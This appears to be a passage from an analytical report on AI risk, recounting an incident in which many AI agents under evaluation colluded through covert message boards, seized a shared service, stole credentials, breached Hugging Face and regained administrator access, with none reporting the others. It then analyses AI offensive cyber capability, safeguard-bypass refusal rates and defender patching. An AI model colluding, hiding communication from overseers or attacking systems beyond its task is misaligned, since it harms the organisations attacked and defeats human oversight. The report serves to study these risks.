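Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at once early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs unexpectedly. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

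OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, nine days after it happened. On 19 July a monitoring tool had alerted staff to unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which recognised some of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model.

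OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner. Agents in training had been leaving notes for one another since May. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents using a shared service as a message board, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July after discovering that agents had taken control of it, and resumed testing two days later. A new message board appeared the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response had not understood the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

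The activity also continued after the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. They didn't need any loyalty to the earlier agents to do this, so preventing AI systems from forming alliances would not be enough to stop one group from benefiting from another's work.

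### Why no agent told people

In July, none of the roughly 1,200 agents reported the others, although Barnett expected plots among AI systems to leak. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered alerting people. If each agent had independently had a 0.25% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would have been about 95%. The true chance per agent was therefore probably below 0.25%, far less than the 5% in the earlier example of a plot. At 0.25%, a plot among 100 agents would stay secret about 78% of the time.

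But nearly all the agents on the board were copies of one model, so 1,200 silent agents may provide little more evidence than a handful would. Some of those that considered reporting thought it wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to contact anyone. Drexler's proposal to make collusion a losing strategy depends on informers having a way to report and a reason to do so, and these agents had neither. A laboratory could rerun the evaluation in a sealed environment with a simple way to contact staff, and see whether the agents still stayed silent.

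Wijk and colleagues could not run that experiment or question the research model. They spent six days at OpenAI, which had the right to remove non-public information from their report. They were not asked to determine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident should cover both questions and could take weeks or months. One incident can prove that AI agents will cooperate in an attack even when no researcher wrote the scenario, but it can't show how often they would, or whether another company's agents would do the same.

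The investigators also needed AI to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators worry that its summaries were too charitable. They noticed no deliberate lies but aren't confident that they would have spotted any. If the summaries were too charitable, the cause could be either sympathy or poor judgement. A second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check, though it might have made the same mistakes.

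## Cyber defence with weaker AI against stronger AI

Computer security is where people are now finding out whether defenders with AI can keep pace with attackers who also have it. Most public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tracked what models can do in cyberattacks since 2023.

### What attacking models can do

AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI models attack them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from a first foothold to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to do so. It finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average,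 compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

That range was easy to attack, with nobody defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then built a harder one, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. The table combines results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May) and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) with run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

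| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats to the test. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could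 break into some British company networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but was unable to successfully attack fully hardened targets. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the same model "Critical" in cybersecurity, partly because it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The testers probably mean different things by "hardened", so it would be unwise to treat any one of these results as the limit of what the model can do.

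AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. It put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure the full ability of the newest models. AISI said in December that it saw no evidence that progress would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

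### Who has the stronger AI

Criminals can't easily use the best closed models for attacks, because developers monitor accounts and train the models to refuse. But criminals can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards. The lag of open models behind closed ones therefore protects defenders who can use the best closed models, but harms those who can use only open ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. It puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on a cyber range called The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that range than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been the strongest of its time, so its lag there seems to be at least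 seven months.

A model that is only months behind another can be much less capable if abilities jumped in that time. GLM-5.2 came out in June, two months after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, but got only about as far on it as a closed model from the previous November. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports a similar gap in a joint British and American study. The open model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, although Kimi K3 was only a little over four months behind on general ability when it came out.

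Haigh expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. He assumes a lag of four to six months, which would put the date between January and March. But AISI says it can't predict from its comparison whether open models will repeat the recent jumps. Uren (2026) wrote in Lawfare in June that open models had already made it pointless to argue about restricting Mythos.

For now, developers are trying to get strong models to defenders first. OpenAI launched its Daybreak programme on 11 May, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*, which names Project Glasswing as one of Anthropic's competing efforts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes Glasswing as a testing alliance that includes rival AI companies. OpenAI offers its specialised cyber models only to defenders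 it has verified. In August, it announced a wider partner scheme for security companies that protect other organisations in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

The programmes give some defenders earlier and fuller access than others. A small group of testers used GPT-6 Astra for advanced security work first, followed by members of a Daybreak tier. Everyone else gets a version that refuses much of that work, and OpenAI warns that its checks may slow or stop legitimate defensive tasks. A town council's only technician may therefore have a model that refuses some defensive work, while a criminal uses an older open model that follows any instruction.

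The head start also depends on keeping attackers away from the closed models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were independent, someone who made ten such attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower because OpenAI has other safeguards, including classifiers that look for misuse across an account.

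### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders have had clear success in finding flaws. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI says its models have helped people find and confirm flaws in Firefox, Safari and the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD. While OpenAI was testing Astra, the model used two previously unknown flaws, which the company began reporting to the software's maintainers. This evidence comes mostly from OpenAI itself, and it covers the discovery of flaws, not how many computers were made safe.

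OpenAI now argues that fixing flaws has become harder than finding them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*. A vulnerability report protects nobody until someone has confirmed the flaw, written and tested a repair, told the affected parties and installed the repair, in the sequence ITPro quotes from the company. AI can speed up the first few steps, but installation often means restarting a machine that a hospital or factory is using, and somebody has to agree to that.

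Reports of real attacks suggest that the main problem is installing fixes, and that most victims needed existing fixes more than a better AI model. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the weaknesses involved were not new, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of that increase may come from people looking harder for signs of AI.

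### Why attack and defence differ

People often say that a defender has to cover every weakness while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a system has 20 weaknesses, and the attacker's AI has a 95% chance of finding each one, while the defender's weaker AI has an 80% chance. If the defender checks once and repairs everything it finds, the attacker will still find at least one remaining weakness about 99% of the time.

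The defender owns the system, though, and can keep checking it before any attacker arrives. After five independent checks, the attacker's chance falls below 1%. Each repair also lasts, unless new software brings the weakness back. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives an example of owners checking their own system, in which the institute's engineers used leading models to look for mistakes in the settings of their research platform.

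Repeated checks only help with weaknesses that the weaker AI could find but happened to miss. If one of the 20 is beyond its ability, the attacker's chance goes back up to 95%, however often the defender checks. The defender's outlook depends on whether the stronger AI finds the same weaknesses more reliably or finds kinds that the weaker one never would. AISI describes the Astra models devising new techniques and doing original security research, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. That is a reason to worry that stronger AIs will find new kinds of weakness.

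Once an attacker is inside a network, the advantage shifts partly to the defender, who has to notice only one of the attacker's steps. If each of 32 steps had an independent 10% chance of alerting someone, an attacker would finish unnoticed only 3% of the time. At 1% per step, it would be 72%. AISI's ranges had no security team, so their results can't show the true detection rate. Irregular's tests are somewhat encouraging, because GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but scored about the same on avoiding detection (52% against 51%). Hugging Face caught the agents that broke into its systems in July, but only after they had taken credentials and private code.

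Attackers also choose their targets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so someone with an equally capable model and no safeguards could try to break into a thousand networks for roughly $168,000 and use whichever attacks succeeded. The owner of any one of those networks could buy the same test for $168, if a developer would sell it.

### Weeks of early access against weeks to patch

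AISI describes the time by which open models lag behind closed ones as preparation time for defenders who have the best closed systems. Whether it is long enough depends on how quickly they prepare.

Suppose a developer gives defenders a new model today, and open models match it in 17 or 30 weeks (about four or seven months). Defenders take four weeks to find a flaw and four more to write, test and publish a repair. Every *h* weeks after that, half of the organisations still without the repair install it. If open models catch up after *W* weeks, the share still exposed is 2^(−(*W* − 8)/*h*). The values of *h* in the table are assumed for illustration.

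| Time for half of the remaining organisations to install the repair | Still exposed after 17 weeks | Still exposed after 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 4 weeks | 21% | 2% |
| 13 weeks | 62% | 31% |
| 52 weeks | 89% | 75% |

Installing fixes faster helps more than using better AI to find and repair flaws. With a 17-week window and *h* (the time it takes to install a fix on half the remaining systems) at 13 weeks, cutting the time spent finding and repairing flaws from eight weeks to one would reduce the exposed share from 62% to 43%. Cutting *h* to four weeks instead would reduce it to 21%. Organisations that install fixes very slowly gain almost nothing from early access, whoever has it.

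The table also understates the risk to defenders, because attackers needn't wait for the window to close. Publishing a repair reveals the flaw to them, and the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warn that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use. If attackers were ready two days after publication and *h* was four weeks, 95% of organisations would still be exposed. This is why the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days.

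### Buterin's argument

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin made the general case for the weaker side in a 2025 response to *AI 2027*. He objected that the scenario lets the leading AI gain enormous destructive power while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. He argued that a world with such powerful AI would also have much better defensive technology, which people with somewhat weaker AI could use. He expected computer security to eventually favour defenders strongly.

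Repeated checking supports Buterin's view of the long run, because a program that stops changing has a limited number of flaws and each repair removes one permanently. The best reply is that people have to survive until then. An attacker can use a new ability on the day it appears, whereas defences have to reach millions of organisations, many of which already fail to install the fixes available to them. In one assessment, the NCSC expects a divide by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't. Buterin's critics could accept all his claims about technology and still expect most of the damage to happen to the systems that fall behind.

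Defenders also need to trust the AI they use. A commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to areas where humans still add something, including threats from insiders. An AI system that inspects and repairs a company's code is itself an insider. OpenAI ran simulations of the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement in the developer's own tests, but a defender who relies on an AI for repairs needs it to behave this way outside those tests too.

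Buterin's conclusion seems right for organisations that can install fixes within days and have a loyal AI only a few months behind the attacker's. It looks much too hopeful for organisations that take a year to install them, and others often depend on those organisations' services.

### Biology, persuasion and war

Software is unusually easy to repair. One corrected file can protect every computer that installs it, whereas protecting people from a new disease takes laboratories, trials, factories and the consent of the people being protected. Buterin's proposals for biology include cleaner indoor air, which would work against many diseases but require equipment in a great many buildings. Attackers face physical obstacles too. AISI finds that leading models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions, but says that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory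 support that PhD researchers give. So both sides move more slowly than in computer security, and early access would help defenders mainly if they used it to build protection that doesn't depend on knowing which disease is coming.

Persuasion has no equivalent of a software patch. Buterin imagines a person using a slightly weaker AI to analyse what a very strong AI persuader says. This could work even if the defender has no head start, since checking a claim is often easier than inventing a persuasive one. But in the experiments where AI beat elite debaters, listeners had no such help. People would also have to consult their AI about messages they already found convincing.

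The biggest difference between war and computer security is how much an attacker loses by failing. A cyber attacker can fail against hundreds of networks and lose little, while a state that fails in an invasion loses soldiers and weapons and invites retaliation. That favours defenders who start with most of the weapons. But defenders in war can't inspect an enemy's plans the way cyber defenders can inspect their own code, and they can't undo a lost battle with a software update. Being a few months behind in AI could matter little if both sides fight with weapons that take years to build, but a great deal if the weapons are mainly software.
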